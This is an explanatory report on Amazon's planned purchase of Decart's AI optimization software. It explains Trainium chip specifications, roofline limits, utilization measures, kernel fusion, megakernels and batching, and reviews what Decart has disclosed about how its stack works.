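# The Decart Optimization Stack and Amazon's Trainium chips

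## What are DOS, Trainium and Annapurna Labs?

On 23 November 2026 Amazon agreed to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), software from the Israeli start-up Decart that makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on a given chip. Decart's three co-founders and their engineers will also move to Amazon (Dina, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*, 2026). Amazon is buying the technology through Annapurna Labs, the unit that designs its chips, including the AI chip Trainium. As of 30 November, regulators had not yet approved the deal (Peddie, *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, 2026).

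The Decart Optimization Stack (DOS) is part of the software that turns an AI model into instructions for a particular chip. A model is a very large set of numbers, together with a description of the arithmetic to do with them, and this software translates that description into instructions the chip can run. Chip makers supply their own versions, and DOS tunes this software more closely to the chip. Decart offers DOS for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It licenses DOS to other companies and also runs its own models on it.

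### Basic terms

A model can be trained to redraw each frame of a live webcam video so that the person in it appears as a cartoon. During training, its developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the output looks right. Running the trained model on new frames is called *inference*. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as any customer has a camera running, so the success of such a product depends on what inference costs.

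Most of the arithmetic in inference is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does this slowly because much of its circuitry is designed to run all kinds of programs reasonably well. An *accelerator* is a chip that devotes far more of its area to units that multiply and add. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Trainium is another.

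A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation of a model on an accelerator. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might brighten every point in the cartoon picture. Producing a single frame means running a long series of kernels. Chips differ in their instructions and memory layout, so the same multiplication needs a different kernel on each kind of chip. This is one reason moving a model from Nvidia to Trainium takes work. Engineers can write kernels by hand, and for Trainium they use the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI). NKI gives them direct access to the chip's instructions, its memory and the order in which it carries out work, according to *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

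Most people who build models never write a kernel. They describe the model in a programming library such as PyTorch, and software called a *compiler* translates the description into instructions for the chip and rearranges the work to suit it. For example, if the cartoon model multiplies a picture by a matrix and then brightens the result, the compiler may cut the picture into tiles and complete both steps on one tile before starting the next. Neuron, Amazon's software kit for Trainium, includes a compiler and a runtime, the program that loads the compiled model onto the chip and manages its execution.

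Cutting a picture into tiles helps because an accelerator can keep the tile it is working on in *SRAM*, a small, fast memory on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic units. *HBM*, or high-bandwidth memory, is much larger and slower, and sits beside the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. In the cartoon example, it would hold the weights. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, compares a trip to distant memory with going down the street for the mail, and SRAM with a mailbox attached to the house. The time spent on repeated trips adds up. A Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.9 terabytes from it per second, so one pass through the whole memory takes about 29 milliseconds.

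Whether 29 milliseconds is long depends on the product. *Latency* is the time one result takes, and *throughput* is the number of results per second. A camera that sends 30 frames a second delivers one about every 33 milliseconds, an interval that GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) uses to explain what live video requires. A chip can easily have good throughput and bad latency at once. For example, a chip might take one frame from each of eight viewers and process the eight together in 80 milliseconds. It produces 100 frames a second in total, but if each viewer's next frame has to wait for the last one, each viewer gets only 12.5 frames a second and the video stutters. The same chip would work very well for a service that captions stored films overnight.

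### Decart

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev founded Decart in 2023. Leitersdorf, the chief executive, earned his doctorate from the Technion, the Israeli technical university, at 23. Shalev grew up in a Haredi (strictly Orthodox) family in Bnei Brak and spent nearly 14 years in military intelligence (Brandwein, 2026, *From Bnei Brak yeshiva to a $7.5 billion exit*). Orian Leitersdorf is the third co-founder in the Amazon deal, although Decart's launch announcement named only Dean Leitersdorf and Shalev.

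Decart's first business was optimization software. When the company announced its existence on 31 October 2024, a little over a year after first raising money, it already had a platform for training and running models, which it credited with a tenfold gain in efficiency (Decart, 2024). It also reported an early profit. SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024) described the product as a tool that helps companies get more out of the chip clusters they use to train and run their models.

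The second product, Oasis, was released at the launch and drew far more attention. It looks like a video game in which the player walks around and breaks or places blocks, but it has no game engine, the software that normally tracks the game world and draws it. Instead, a model generates each frame from the preceding frames and the player's key presses. To train it, the team recorded themselves playing and used the recordings to build a small model that identifies the player's action at each moment. They then used that small model to label the rest of the training video.

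The way Decart got Oasis to run in real time helps explain what DOS later became. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, Leitersdorf recalled that in the summer of 2024 people kept saying live AI video would have to wait for Nvidia's next chips, because the current one, the H100, could not do it. Decart got it to work on the H100 by changing the model's architecture and the way it trained the model. It also wrote its own kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and replaced much of PyTorch's system for freeing unused memory. Leitersdorf thought neither the model changes nor the software changes would have been enough alone. Shaping a model to fit the chip it will run on is called *co-design*, and Decart later took the same approach to Trainium. Leitersdorf has an interest in the story and was speaking to one of his own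 investors, but people could play Oasis in a browser, which would be fairly hard to fake.

Decart's other main model, Lucy, edits live video. An earlier model of the same kind, Mirage, could turn a music video into a snowy cartoon landscape as the video played. Decart says Lucy responds in under 30 milliseconds and sells it for uses such as virtual try-on in online shops and advertising inside videos. The company now presents Oasis chiefly as a simulator for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It calls both Lucy and Oasis world models, meaning models that generate an environment and keep updating it in response to the user's actions.

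Decart raised $21 million in its first announced round and another $32 million in December 2024, at a reported valuation of $500 million. It raised a further $100 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. A $300 million round in May 2026, which included Nvidia, brought the total to more than $450 million. Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) gives the valuation in that round as $4 billion.

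Decart seems to have needed little of this. Leitersdorf told Garfinkle in 2025 that the company had spent less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised by then. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), cloud providers and AI laboratories were paying for the optimization technology under multimillion-dollar contracts, and that income covered much of the cost of Decart's own heavy use of chips. Nobody outside the company can say how much income there was. Decart speaks of "significant revenue", but had published no figure by October 2026, when Bishop (2026) looked into it in *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup*. Leitersdorf's stated ambition at the time of the 2025 round was a consumer app with a billion users, but Amazon is buying the optimization side of the company.

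### Annapurna Labs

Annapurna Labs has a similar history, a decade earlier. It started in 2011 as a "fabless" chip company, one that designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, according to Amazon's job advertisement *Chip Design Engineer*. Amazon bought it in 2015 for $350 million according to Goldman (2025), or $370 million according to Globes' *Amazon's Israeli chip acquisition pays off handsomely*. Seven years later, Globes cited a report that one Annapurna product, the Graviton processor, was bringing in $5 billion a year.

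Four families of Annapurna hardware now run in Amazon's data centers. Nitro cards handle networking and security, which frees a server's main processor for the customer's work. Graviton is a general-purpose main processor. Inferentia and Trainium are accelerators named for inference and training, though Amazon now sells Trainium for both.

Until now, customers have only been able to rent these chips through AWS, as IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* describes. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has announced sales of Trainium3 to outside buyers for 2027. It traces the plan to a December 2025 reorganization that moved Annapurna out from under the head of AWS and into a separate organization led by Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy. DeSantis is also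 responsible for Amazon's own large AI models, so the Decart team will join an organization whose leader oversees both the chips and some of the models that run on them.

### The Trainium chips

Amazon began renting out the first Trainium in 2022 and Trainium2 in late 2024. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025 in machines called UltraServers. An UltraServer is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to share the work of one model. The Trainium3 version holds up to 144 chips, and each can exchange 2 terabytes a second with the others.

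| Trainium3 | One chip | UltraServer with 144 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at FP8 | about 2.5 petaflops | 362 petaflops |
| HBM3e memory | 144 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 706 TB/s |

A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. FP8 is a number format that uses eight bits, or one byte, for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and the chip can process more of them per second, so a performance figure means little unless its format is given. HBM3e is a recent version of HBM. All the arithmetic and bandwidth figures are maximums from AWS's specifications, not measurements of the speed a real model reaches.

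AWS also advertises the new UltraServer as having up to 4.4 times the performance and 3.9 times the memory bandwidth of the Trainium2 model. These figures are for whole servers, and the new server has more than twice as many chips, so the gain in arithmetic performance per chip is at most about 2.2-fold. That is still a large gain for one generation, but the per-chip figure is the right one for comparing a result on Trainium3 with one on Trainium2.

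Trainium3 is still the newest generation on general sale. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, which pairs the chip with a second one built around SRAM and is so far available only as a limited preview. The two chips split the work of running a language model. Trainium3 handles prefill, the phase in which the model takes in the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. The SRAM chip handles decode, the phase in which the model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, which requires a lot of reading from memory for every token. Dotson reports that Ergo, a language model Amazon released the same day, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two together. Decart's published work with Lucy 2, the version of its video model that runs on Amazon's hardware, is about the standard Trainium3.

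Matt Garman, the head of AWS, expects the first UltraServers with Trainium4, the successor to Trainium3, to enter production in the second half of 2027, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. Garman promised twice the memory of Trainium3 and five times the bandwidth, or 288 gigabytes and about 24.5 terabytes a second per chip. He also promised ten times the speed for arithmetic in FP4, a format half as long as FP8. Arithmetic speed would thus grow twice as much as memory bandwidth, which would make it harder than on Trainium3 for software like DOS to keep the arithmetic units busy.

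## Why do AI chips run below their rated speed, and what can software do about it?

A chip's rated speed is the number of operations per second its arithmetic units could do if their data were always ready. In practice, the units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or another chip. Starting each kernel also takes time, as does waiting for the slowest part of the chip to finish before the next kernel can begin. Software can remove much of this idle time.

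### The roofline rule

How fast a task can run depends on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it reads from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, set out the rule that engineers still use:

*attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

On a graph, this limit rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then levels off at the chip's peak speed. Where the line slopes, a task is *memory-bound*, so faster memory would speed it up but more arithmetic units would not. Where the line is flat, the task is *compute-bound*, and more arithmetic units would help but faster memory would not.

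AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists Trainium3's peak FP8 speed as 2,517 teraflops. Dividing that by the memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second gives about 514 operations per byte. A task that does fewer operations per byte cannot reach the peak, however good its kernels are.

A language model writing an answer for one user does far less arithmetic per byte. For every token, it has to read all the weights it uses, and it uses each of them for one multiplication and one addition. With one-byte FP8 weights, that is 2 operations per byte. At 4.9 terabytes per second, the chip can therefore reach at most 9.8 teraflops, or about 0.4% of its peak. Reading 4.9 gigabytes of weights takes a millisecond, while the arithmetic on them takes about 4 microseconds.

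Most programs do not even reach the roof. Williams and colleagues drew "ceilings" below it, and a program needs a particular optimization to pass each one. On an AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 gigaflops, a program could reach only 2.2 if it had an uneven mix of additions and multiplications and did not use instructions that process several numbers at once. The rated peak is itself somewhat overstated. According to *All About Rooflines*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Google DeepMind researchers, Nvidia's H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak, while Google's TPUs get closer to 95%.

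### Batching and latency

The simplest way to do more arithmetic per byte is to use each weight several times while it is on the chip. If a language model processes one token for each of two users together, it reads the weights once for both, which doubles the arithmetic to 4 operations per byte. On Trainium3 in FP8, the ratio reaches 514 operations per byte at about 257 users.

Up to that point, batching seems to add almost no time. One Trainium3 takes about 2 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 10 billion FP8 weights, and 8 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Doing the arithmetic for one token for each of 100 users takes 0.8 milliseconds, which fits easily within the 2 milliseconds the chip needs for one user.

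Larger batches don't help with attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier tokens. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each user has a separate cache, so data read for one user can't be reused for another. Attention therefore performs only about one operation per byte read, whatever the batch size.

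How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates what this does to Llama 2-13B, a language model from Meta, on eight TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context per user. With one user, each step takes at least 5 milliseconds, so the chips generate at most 201 tokens a second. With 240 users, each step takes 249 milliseconds, and the chips generate 964 tokens a second in total. Total output rises less than fivefold, while each user waits 50 times as long for the next token. The eight chips could not actually hold the caches for 240 users, because the whole batch needs more than 12 times their memory.

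*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OPT-2.7B, a small language model, on one H100. Going from one request at a time to 256 raised output only about 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens a second. Recasens and colleagues found that output levelled off because the chip was still waiting for memory, with attention kernels stalled for more than half of their cycles. Engineers had often attributed the levelling off to the chip reaching the limit of its arithmetic speed.

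Live video makes batching harder because a service cannot batch a viewer's current frame with frames the camera has not yet captured. It can batch across viewers, but this adds latency, as described above. Unlike a language model generating one token, a model that generates a whole frame in one pass can use each weight on many patches of the picture, so it can be compute-bound even with a single viewer.

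### Model FLOPS Utilization

For a compute-bound model, the usual measure of how well it uses the chip is *Model FLOPS Utilization* (MFU):

*MFU = (operations per result × results per second) ÷ peak operations per second*

A result can be a token, a frame or a training step. Suppose a video model needs 20 trillion operations per frame and one Trainium3 produces 100 frames a second. That is 2,000 trillion operations a second, or 2 petaflops. Dividing that by the chip's rated speed of 2.52 petaflops gives an MFU of about 79%.

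The number of operations comes from the model's design, so a program that computes the same thing twice does not score higher. A related measure, Hardware FLOPS Utilization, counts the repeated work. AWS reports both in its profiling tool for Trainium.

Most of the confusion comes from the peak, because a chip has a different peak for each number format. Trainium3's dense peak in BF16, a common 16-bit format, is 671 teraflops, about a quarter of its FP8 peak. The table considers the same video model at two speeds, one plausible for BF16 and the other for FP8.

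| 20 trillion operations per frame | Share of BF16 peak (671 teraflops) | Share of FP8 peak (2,517 teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames a second, computed in BF16 | 75% | 20% |
| 100 frames a second, computed in FP8 | 298% | 79% |

Only 75% and 79% are sensible figures here, because only they divide by the peak for the format in use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) defines MFU this way, but *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. Reports of MFU should therefore state the format and peak used. Chip makers also advertise "sparse" peaks, which a chip can reach only when many of the weights are zero and it can skip them. Trainium3's sparse 16-bit peak is 2,517 teraflops, the same as its FP8 peak, so the two are easy to confuse. The cloud company CoreWeave tells customers in its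 guide *Measuring MFU and job performance* to use the dense figure for the format they train in.

MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display, which is usually the share of time in which any kernel is running, even one that is only waiting for memory. Enskat and Wiesner measured both in almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU. On an AMD chip, utilization was 100% at every batch size. Average MFU across the GPUs rose from about 1% at a batch size of 1 to between 28% and 44% at 128. They had switched off the more efficient attention kernels, so well-tuned software would probably have achieved a higher MFU. Power consumption at a batch size of 1 was still about 60% of its level at 128, so using a chip inefficiently saves little electricity.

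Large training runs can also fall far below a chip's rated speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that pretraining on Nvidia's B300 ran at a steady 21% of the dense BF16 peak after optimization. The average was 18% when the slow period after each restart was included.

MFU is the wrong measure for memory-bound work. The language model in the earlier example could be perfectly optimized and still have an MFU of only 0.4%. For such work, engineers usually report instead the share of memory bandwidth used.

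### Kernel fusion

A memory-bound model runs faster if it moves fewer bytes, and the standard way to do this is *kernel fusion*, as in multiplying and brightening the cartoon picture tile by tile. Suppose the multiplication produces 100 megabytes of results. With two separate kernels, the first would have to write the results to HBM and the second would have to read them back. On Trainium3, the write and read together take about 41 microseconds, far longer than the brightening itself. A fused kernel avoids both. If a frame involves 250 such pairs of operations, fusion saves about 10 milliseconds, nearly a third of the time between frames in a 30-frame-a-second video.

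*FlashAttention*, a widely used attention kernel, applies the same idea on a larger scale. Attention compares every token in a text with every other token, so 8,192 tokens produce a table of 67 million scores for each of the model's many attention heads. In a 16-bit format, each table takes up 134 megabytes. FlashAttention computes the table tile by tile in SRAM and never writes the whole table to HBM.

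SRAM capacity limits how much a kernel can fuse. Trainium3's main on-chip memory holds 256 megabytes, or 32 for each of its eight NeuronCores. Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* explains that if a kernel needs more than fits, the compiler has to move data out to HBM and back. The benefit of fusing is then lost.

Compilers fuse many operations automatically. AWS's *Kernel optimization* says that its compiler, like any general-purpose one, may make choices that work well for most models but not for a particular one. Specialists may therefore be able to improve performance by writing the most important kernels by hand.

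### Single large kernels

Ordinary fusion joins two or three kernels. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford (2025) joined about a hundred, turning an entire pass through a language model into one "megakernel". They ran Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, for one user on one H100, which is about as memory-bound as a task can be.

The model's weights take up 2.48 gigabytes and the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so the memory allows about 1,350 passes a second. A conventional program launches seven kernels for each of the model's 16 layers, or 112 per pass, and each launch takes 1.3 to 2.1 microseconds. Every part of the chip must finish one kernel before any part can start the next, and the next kernel's weights don't begin to arrive until then. If these delays add 5 microseconds per kernel, the rate falls to about 770 passes a second.

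In the megakernel, each of the GPU's processors works through its own list of small tasks, which the host computer prepares in advance. Counters in memory record which results are ready, so a processor can start a task as soon as that task's inputs exist. It can also load the next task's weights while still storing the last task's results. The megakernel used 78% of the H100's bandwidth, while vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, each used at most half. The megakernel ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang.

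This demonstration used a tiny model, and it was unclear whether the gain would carry over to a working service. *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (September 2026), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, provides a better test. North Mini Code is a coding model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. On one H100 in BF16, memory bandwidth limits it to about 470 tokens a second for a single user. vLLM reached 185 tokens a second, or 39% of the limit. Cohere's megakernel reached 292, or 62%, which is 1.58 times as fast as vLLM.

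The gain was smaller in the full service, which handled up to eight requests at once and had to process real prompts. Across five sets of test questions, Cohere measured average output rates 1.25 to 1.41 times vLLM's. One reason is that the megakernel covers only decode, the stage that generates the answer. Ordinary kernels still process each new prompt, and all other requests have to stop until that finishes.

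These are rates per token, but users may care more about how long the whole job takes. On one coding test, Cohere's engine was 1.28 times as fast per token but took 13% longer to finish because it generated 45% more tokens. Cohere does not explain why it generated more. It checked accuracy on a different test, where the two engines scored about the same.

The order of the tasks mattered nearly as much as the kernels. When Cohere moved all the attention work in each layer ahead of another large block of work, without changing the kernels, single-user speed fell by 19%. Cohere's engineers say they can't fully explain why one order is faster than another, and they found the best one partly by trial and error.

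Writing such kernels by hand takes skilled people, though Cohere says it is easier than its reputation suggests. Compilers are beginning to write them too. *MPK* (2026) describes one that builds megakernels and cuts latency by up to 1.7 times compared with systems that launch a separate kernel for each operation.

### Overlapping communication with computation

A model that is too large or too slow for one chip has to run on several, which must exchange partial results. Even adding up one number from every chip and sending back the total takes about 30 microseconds on a server with eight H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. With two such exchanges in each of 80 layers, these fixed delays alone would add 4.8 milliseconds per token.

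Software can hide some of the time spent exchanging data by giving the arithmetic units other work during the exchange. If a layer needs 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4 of communication, running one after the other takes 10 milliseconds, and overlapping them perfectly takes 6. Overlap can at best halve the time, and only when the two parts are equally long. It also requires work that does not depend on the data still in transit, which can be difficult to find.

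Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *We Bought the Whole GPU*, tried this with Llama-70B on eight H100s. They split the threads on each processor into groups, one to load data, one to compute and one to store results, including on other GPUs. While the storing group sent a result across the network, the computing group moved on to the next task. They also mixed kinds of task, so that some processors could do heavy arithmetic while others were limited by the network.

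In a test with 65,536 prompts, the team's program processed 23,468 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers, compared with 19,170 for SGLang. The 22% gain is much smaller than in the single-user case because a large batch already keeps the chips fairly busy. Mixing the tasks contributed about 6% at a batch size of 8,192 and almost nothing at 1,024. The team describes the program as research code that is sensitive to compiler versions, and does not intend to support it.

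Some of the speedup came from dividing the model differently. Each GPU kept a full copy of one matrix that the GPUs would normally share. This cut the network traffic for that step to an eighth, but the copy took up 9 gigabytes of memory on every GPU and reduced the largest possible batch by about 15%.

### Lower-precision numbers

Shorter numbers can save both reading time and arithmetic time. According to AWS, Trainium3's matrix unit takes in four times as many FP8 numbers per clock cycle as 16-bit ones. Nearly all of the chip's gain in peak arithmetic speed over Trainium2 is in FP8, where the peak per chip rose from 1,299 to 2,517 teraflops. The BF16 peak rose only from 667 to 671 teraflops, so a compute-bound model that stays in BF16 will run hardly any faster on the newer chip.

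Using fewer bits does not always speed up both memory reads and arithmetic. Trainium3 has the same peak speed for FP4 as for FP8, so moving from eight bits to four halves the reading time but does not make the arithmetic faster. This helps a memory-bound model but does little for a compute-bound one. A developer can also store the weights in eight bits and do the arithmetic in 16. On a TPU v5e, this halves the batch size needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, from 240 tokens to 120.

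Changing number formats or kernels can reduce a model's accuracy, because a small rounding difference can change one token, and every later token then builds on that change. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation*, saw this when they moved a speech model to faster serving software. In a 32-bit format, the old and new software produced identical output. In BF16, with a different attention kernel, the outputs diverged at around the 34th token. Most quality scores barely moved, but the word error rate of the generated speech rose from 2.7% to 3.3%. A team that changes formats or kernels therefore has to test the model's output again, which adds to the work of optimization.

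### Scheduling requests

Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, which makes it hard to keep a batch full. Suppose a chip processes eight requests together, seven of which need 100 tokens and one 1,000. If the batch stays fixed until the longest request finishes, the chip runs 1,000 steps and could generate 8,000 tokens, but it generates only 1,700 useful ones, or about 21%.

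With *continuous batching*, the scheduler removes finished requests after every step and admits new ones in their place. vLLM does this and also stores the KV cache in small blocks, assigning them only as an answer grows, so more requests fit in memory.

The gain can be large when the original program is inefficient. Wang and colleagues began with a program that handled one request at a time on an H100 and produced 52.7 tokens a second, with an MFU of 0.096%. With continuous batching and 512 requests in the system, it produced 5,694.5 tokens a second at an MFU of 9.95%. Throughput rose 108-fold, but each request averaged only about 11 tokens a second, including any time in the queue, compared with 52.7 for a single user of the original program.

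The largest batch that fits is therefore not always the best one. Recasens and colleagues found that OPT-2.7B came close to its maximum throughput with half the memory set aside for its KV cache. They used the spare memory to run a second copy of the model on the same chip, so one copy could compute while the other waited for data. Compared with one copy that had all the memory, this raised throughput by 7.5% for OPT-2.7B and 34% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

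## What is publicly known about how DOS works?

Decart has named the parts of DOS and published figures for its speed, but it has not explained how the software works in detail. Decart's publication list (Decart, 2026) includes posts about its models and papers on subjects such as memory in video models, but nothing on the internals of DOS. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, also noted that the company had shared little. Most of the useful technical detail comes from short engineering notes that Decart released with its own video models. Those models run on DOS, but it is unclear how much of that engineering a company licensing DOS would get.

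### From GPU optimization to DOS 2.0

DOS began as software for Nvidia GPUs, and training was a large part of its early appeal. At its launch in October 2024, Decart promised customers that training on a cluster would stay stable when hardware failed. According to All Global News' *Decart Raises $32M to Develop AI Technology and Open World Apps*, which seems to be a rewrite of a TechCrunch article, the software was based on Leitersdorf's academic research and was meant to fund the company before it announced its plans.

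In the Sequoia Capital interview, Leitersdorf said that Oasis took 20 hours to train, while other laboratories would usually have needed about two weeks, or 17 times as long. He attributed the difference to the other laboratories' less optimized software and to their training runs crashing every few hours or days. Dust on a cable between two machines could stop a run without any error message pointing to the cable. Decart kept an internal document of about 200 pages on such failures. Some of what it sold early on was therefore probably experience with unreliable clusters rather than fast kernels. Leitersdorf did not say how much each factor contributed to the difference in training time.

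DOS later supported a wider range of chips. In December 2024 SiliconANGLE reported that Decart planned to run future versions of Oasis on chips from Etched, a start-up that designs accelerators for transformers, the type of model behind Oasis. DOS 2.0, which Decart launched on 18 May 2026, instead supports Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Trainium. The launch announcement lists the kinds of model DOS 2.0 can run and gives some speeds, but does not describe how the software differs from the first version.

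Decart has kept most of its licensees secret, and an August 2026 profile by Contrary Research refers to "unnamed" cloud providers and AI laboratories among them. The closest thing to a revenue figure is Leitersdorf's statement in Calcalist's *Decart hits $3.1 billion valuation on $100 million raise* (2025) that GPU acceleration brought in "tens of millions of dollars". The May 2026 announcement names Amazon as a strategic customer. It also describes Decart's backers, who include Nvidia, Adobe and Toyota, as both customers and investors, but does not say which of them license DOS and which use the video models.

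Decart's *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, the product page for DOS, lists four groups of customers. Model developers can use DOS to train and run their models at lower cost, and chip manufacturers can use it to show in benchmarks what their chips can do. Inference platforms, which run models for other companies, can serve more users per chip. The fourth group is enterprises that use AI in their own business. Model developers and inference platforms could get very different gains from the same software, because a developer can change a model's design before training it, while a platform usually has to run the model its customers chose.

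### The five layers

The May 2026 announcement lists five layers of DOS: hardware-aware model design, kernel tooling, proprietary compilers, inference optimization and productization. The product page gives a narrower description, in which DOS "sits between the model and the chip" and tunes the kernels, compilers and runtime to get "the same model running faster". This description leaves out redesigning a model to suit a chip, which the announcement includes.

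Hardware-aware model design is Decart's name for the co-design described earlier. Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2* (January 2026) explains roughly how it works. Engineers run microbenchmarks, small programs that each test one aspect of the chip's behavior, until they can predict its timing to the clock cycle, then choose the video model's architecture to suit. Suppose the tests show that a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 128 numbers wide. A layer 130 numbers wide needs two blocks, and nearly half of the arithmetic is wasted on padding. Making the layer 128 wide halves the work. Decart has not published its measurements, the layer sizes it chose, or how much retraining an existing model would need.

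Kernel tooling could mean a library of finished kernels, or tools that help engineers write and test new ones. Decart doesn't say which, but it described some of its kernels in a July 2025 technical report on MirageLSD, the model behind Mirage. To generate each frame in under 40 milliseconds, Decart's engineers wrote megakernels for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. These kernels also handle communication between GPUs, so that it can take place during the arithmetic. The report cites the Stanford megakernel work described above, so the basic method was public, but Decart hasn't released the code or the details of how it applied the method to video.

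Kfir Aberman, a founding member of Decart, writes in Techzine's *How our team optimizes infrastructure for minimal AI video processing latency* that a GPU typically runs several hundred small kernels, and that combining them into a single megakernel sped up processing "by an order of magnitude". This is a much larger speedup than the Stanford team or Cohere achieved with the megakernels described above.

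The delay between kernels probably can't explain a tenfold speedup. If there are 500 kernels with a delay of 5 microseconds each, the delays total 2.5 milliseconds. Removing them makes the whole pass ten times as fast only if the remaining work takes less than 0.3 milliseconds, which is very short for a large video model. Most of the speedup would have to come from moving less data to and from HBM, or from comparison with a slow original program. Aberman does not say what the original program was.

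*Inference optimization* is the vaguest of the five names, since it could cover nearly everything in the previous section. Decart's *Lucy 2.5* (July 2026) gives three examples: shorter number formats, a way to skip part of the attention calculation, and more kernel fusion. The formats are MXFP8 and NVFP4, which use eight and four bits per number. In both, each small block of numbers shares a scale factor, which limits the loss of accuracy. Decart reports speedups of up to fourfold on compute-bound operations. That is plausible, since on Trainium3, for example, peak throughput in FP8 is 3.75 times that in BF16. NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format, so at least some of this work was for Nvidia chips.

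Attention takes up most of the computing time in Lucy 2.5. Decart's algorithm looks for calculations within each attention step that make no useful difference and skips them. If attention took 60% of the time and the algorithm skipped half of it without adding overhead, the model would run about 1.4 times as fast. Decart gives neither percentage. It says skipping these calculations doesn't reduce accuracy, but the post contains no test results that would let an outside engineer check this. Decart has disclosed even less about how DOS works for language models, and has not said how it schedules requests or manages the KV cache.

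The last layer, productization, turns a fast model into a usable service. For Lucy 2, Decart built its own system to carry video between the user and the accelerator, using WebRTC, a standard for live video in web browsers. This was worth doing because a model that generates a frame in 30 milliseconds still feels slow if the network software holds each frame for another 200 milliseconds.

Decart promises companies that license DOS that the software will fit into their existing infrastructure without replacing it, which suggests that customers keep their own servers or cloud provider. It is less clear what Decart delivers, which could be a library, a complete program for running models, or a team of specialists who tune the customer's code. Decart also does not say whether customers have to hand over their model's weights.

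SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026) reports that optimizing a model for a new chip can take months, and that Decart says DOS cuts this to a few weeks. A fully automatic compiler would presumably need hours, so people probably still do much of the work for each model.

### Does DOS replace the chip maker's compiler?

"Proprietary compilers" could refer to two kinds of software. As the cloud company General Compute explains, a GPU maker supplies a compiler that turns each kernel's code into machine instructions. A higher-level compiler turns the description of a model into a sequence of kernels. Decart may have written its own version of either or both. It may also have written a program that rearranges the model before passing it to the chip maker's compiler.

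Deutscher considers it unclear whether Decart offers DOS as an alternative to the compilers that come with the chips. The available evidence suggests that DOS uses at least some of the chip makers' software. Decart wrote MirageLSD's megakernels in CUDA, and programmers normally use Nvidia's compiler to turn CUDA code into machine instructions. Decart also wrote some GPU assembly code, which lets a programmer control individual instructions and so leaves fewer decisions to the compiler. As for Trainium, Nafea Bshara, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, said in the May 2026 announcement that Decart had "embraced our newest software libraries". Decart could still have its own compiler for the higher-level work.

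Whether DOS relies on the chip maker's compiler or replaces it affects how much maintenance DOS needs. If it relies on that compiler, a compiler update could slow down a tuned model, and someone would have to test the model again. If DOS replaces the compiler entirely, Decart has to add support for every new chip itself. Customers would also want to know whether Decart or the chip maker is responsible when a compiled model gives wrong results.

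### The 100-fold cost claim

In May 2026 Decart claimed "more than a 100x improvement in cost efficiency" without naming a baseline. Decart's *Introducing Oasis 3* repeated the 100-fold figure a month later, again without a baseline.

Older comparisons give some idea of what Decart may have had in mind. In December 2024, according to All Global News, Leitersdorf said that Decart's software could cut a typical cost of $100 an hour to 25 cents, a 400-fold saving. In August 2025, Calcalist compared less than 25 cents for an hour of Decart's generated video with $1,400 for Google's Veo 3 Fast video model. That 5,600-fold difference is between two different models, and the Veo figure works out at 39 cents a second, which looks more like a customer price than the cost of running the chips.

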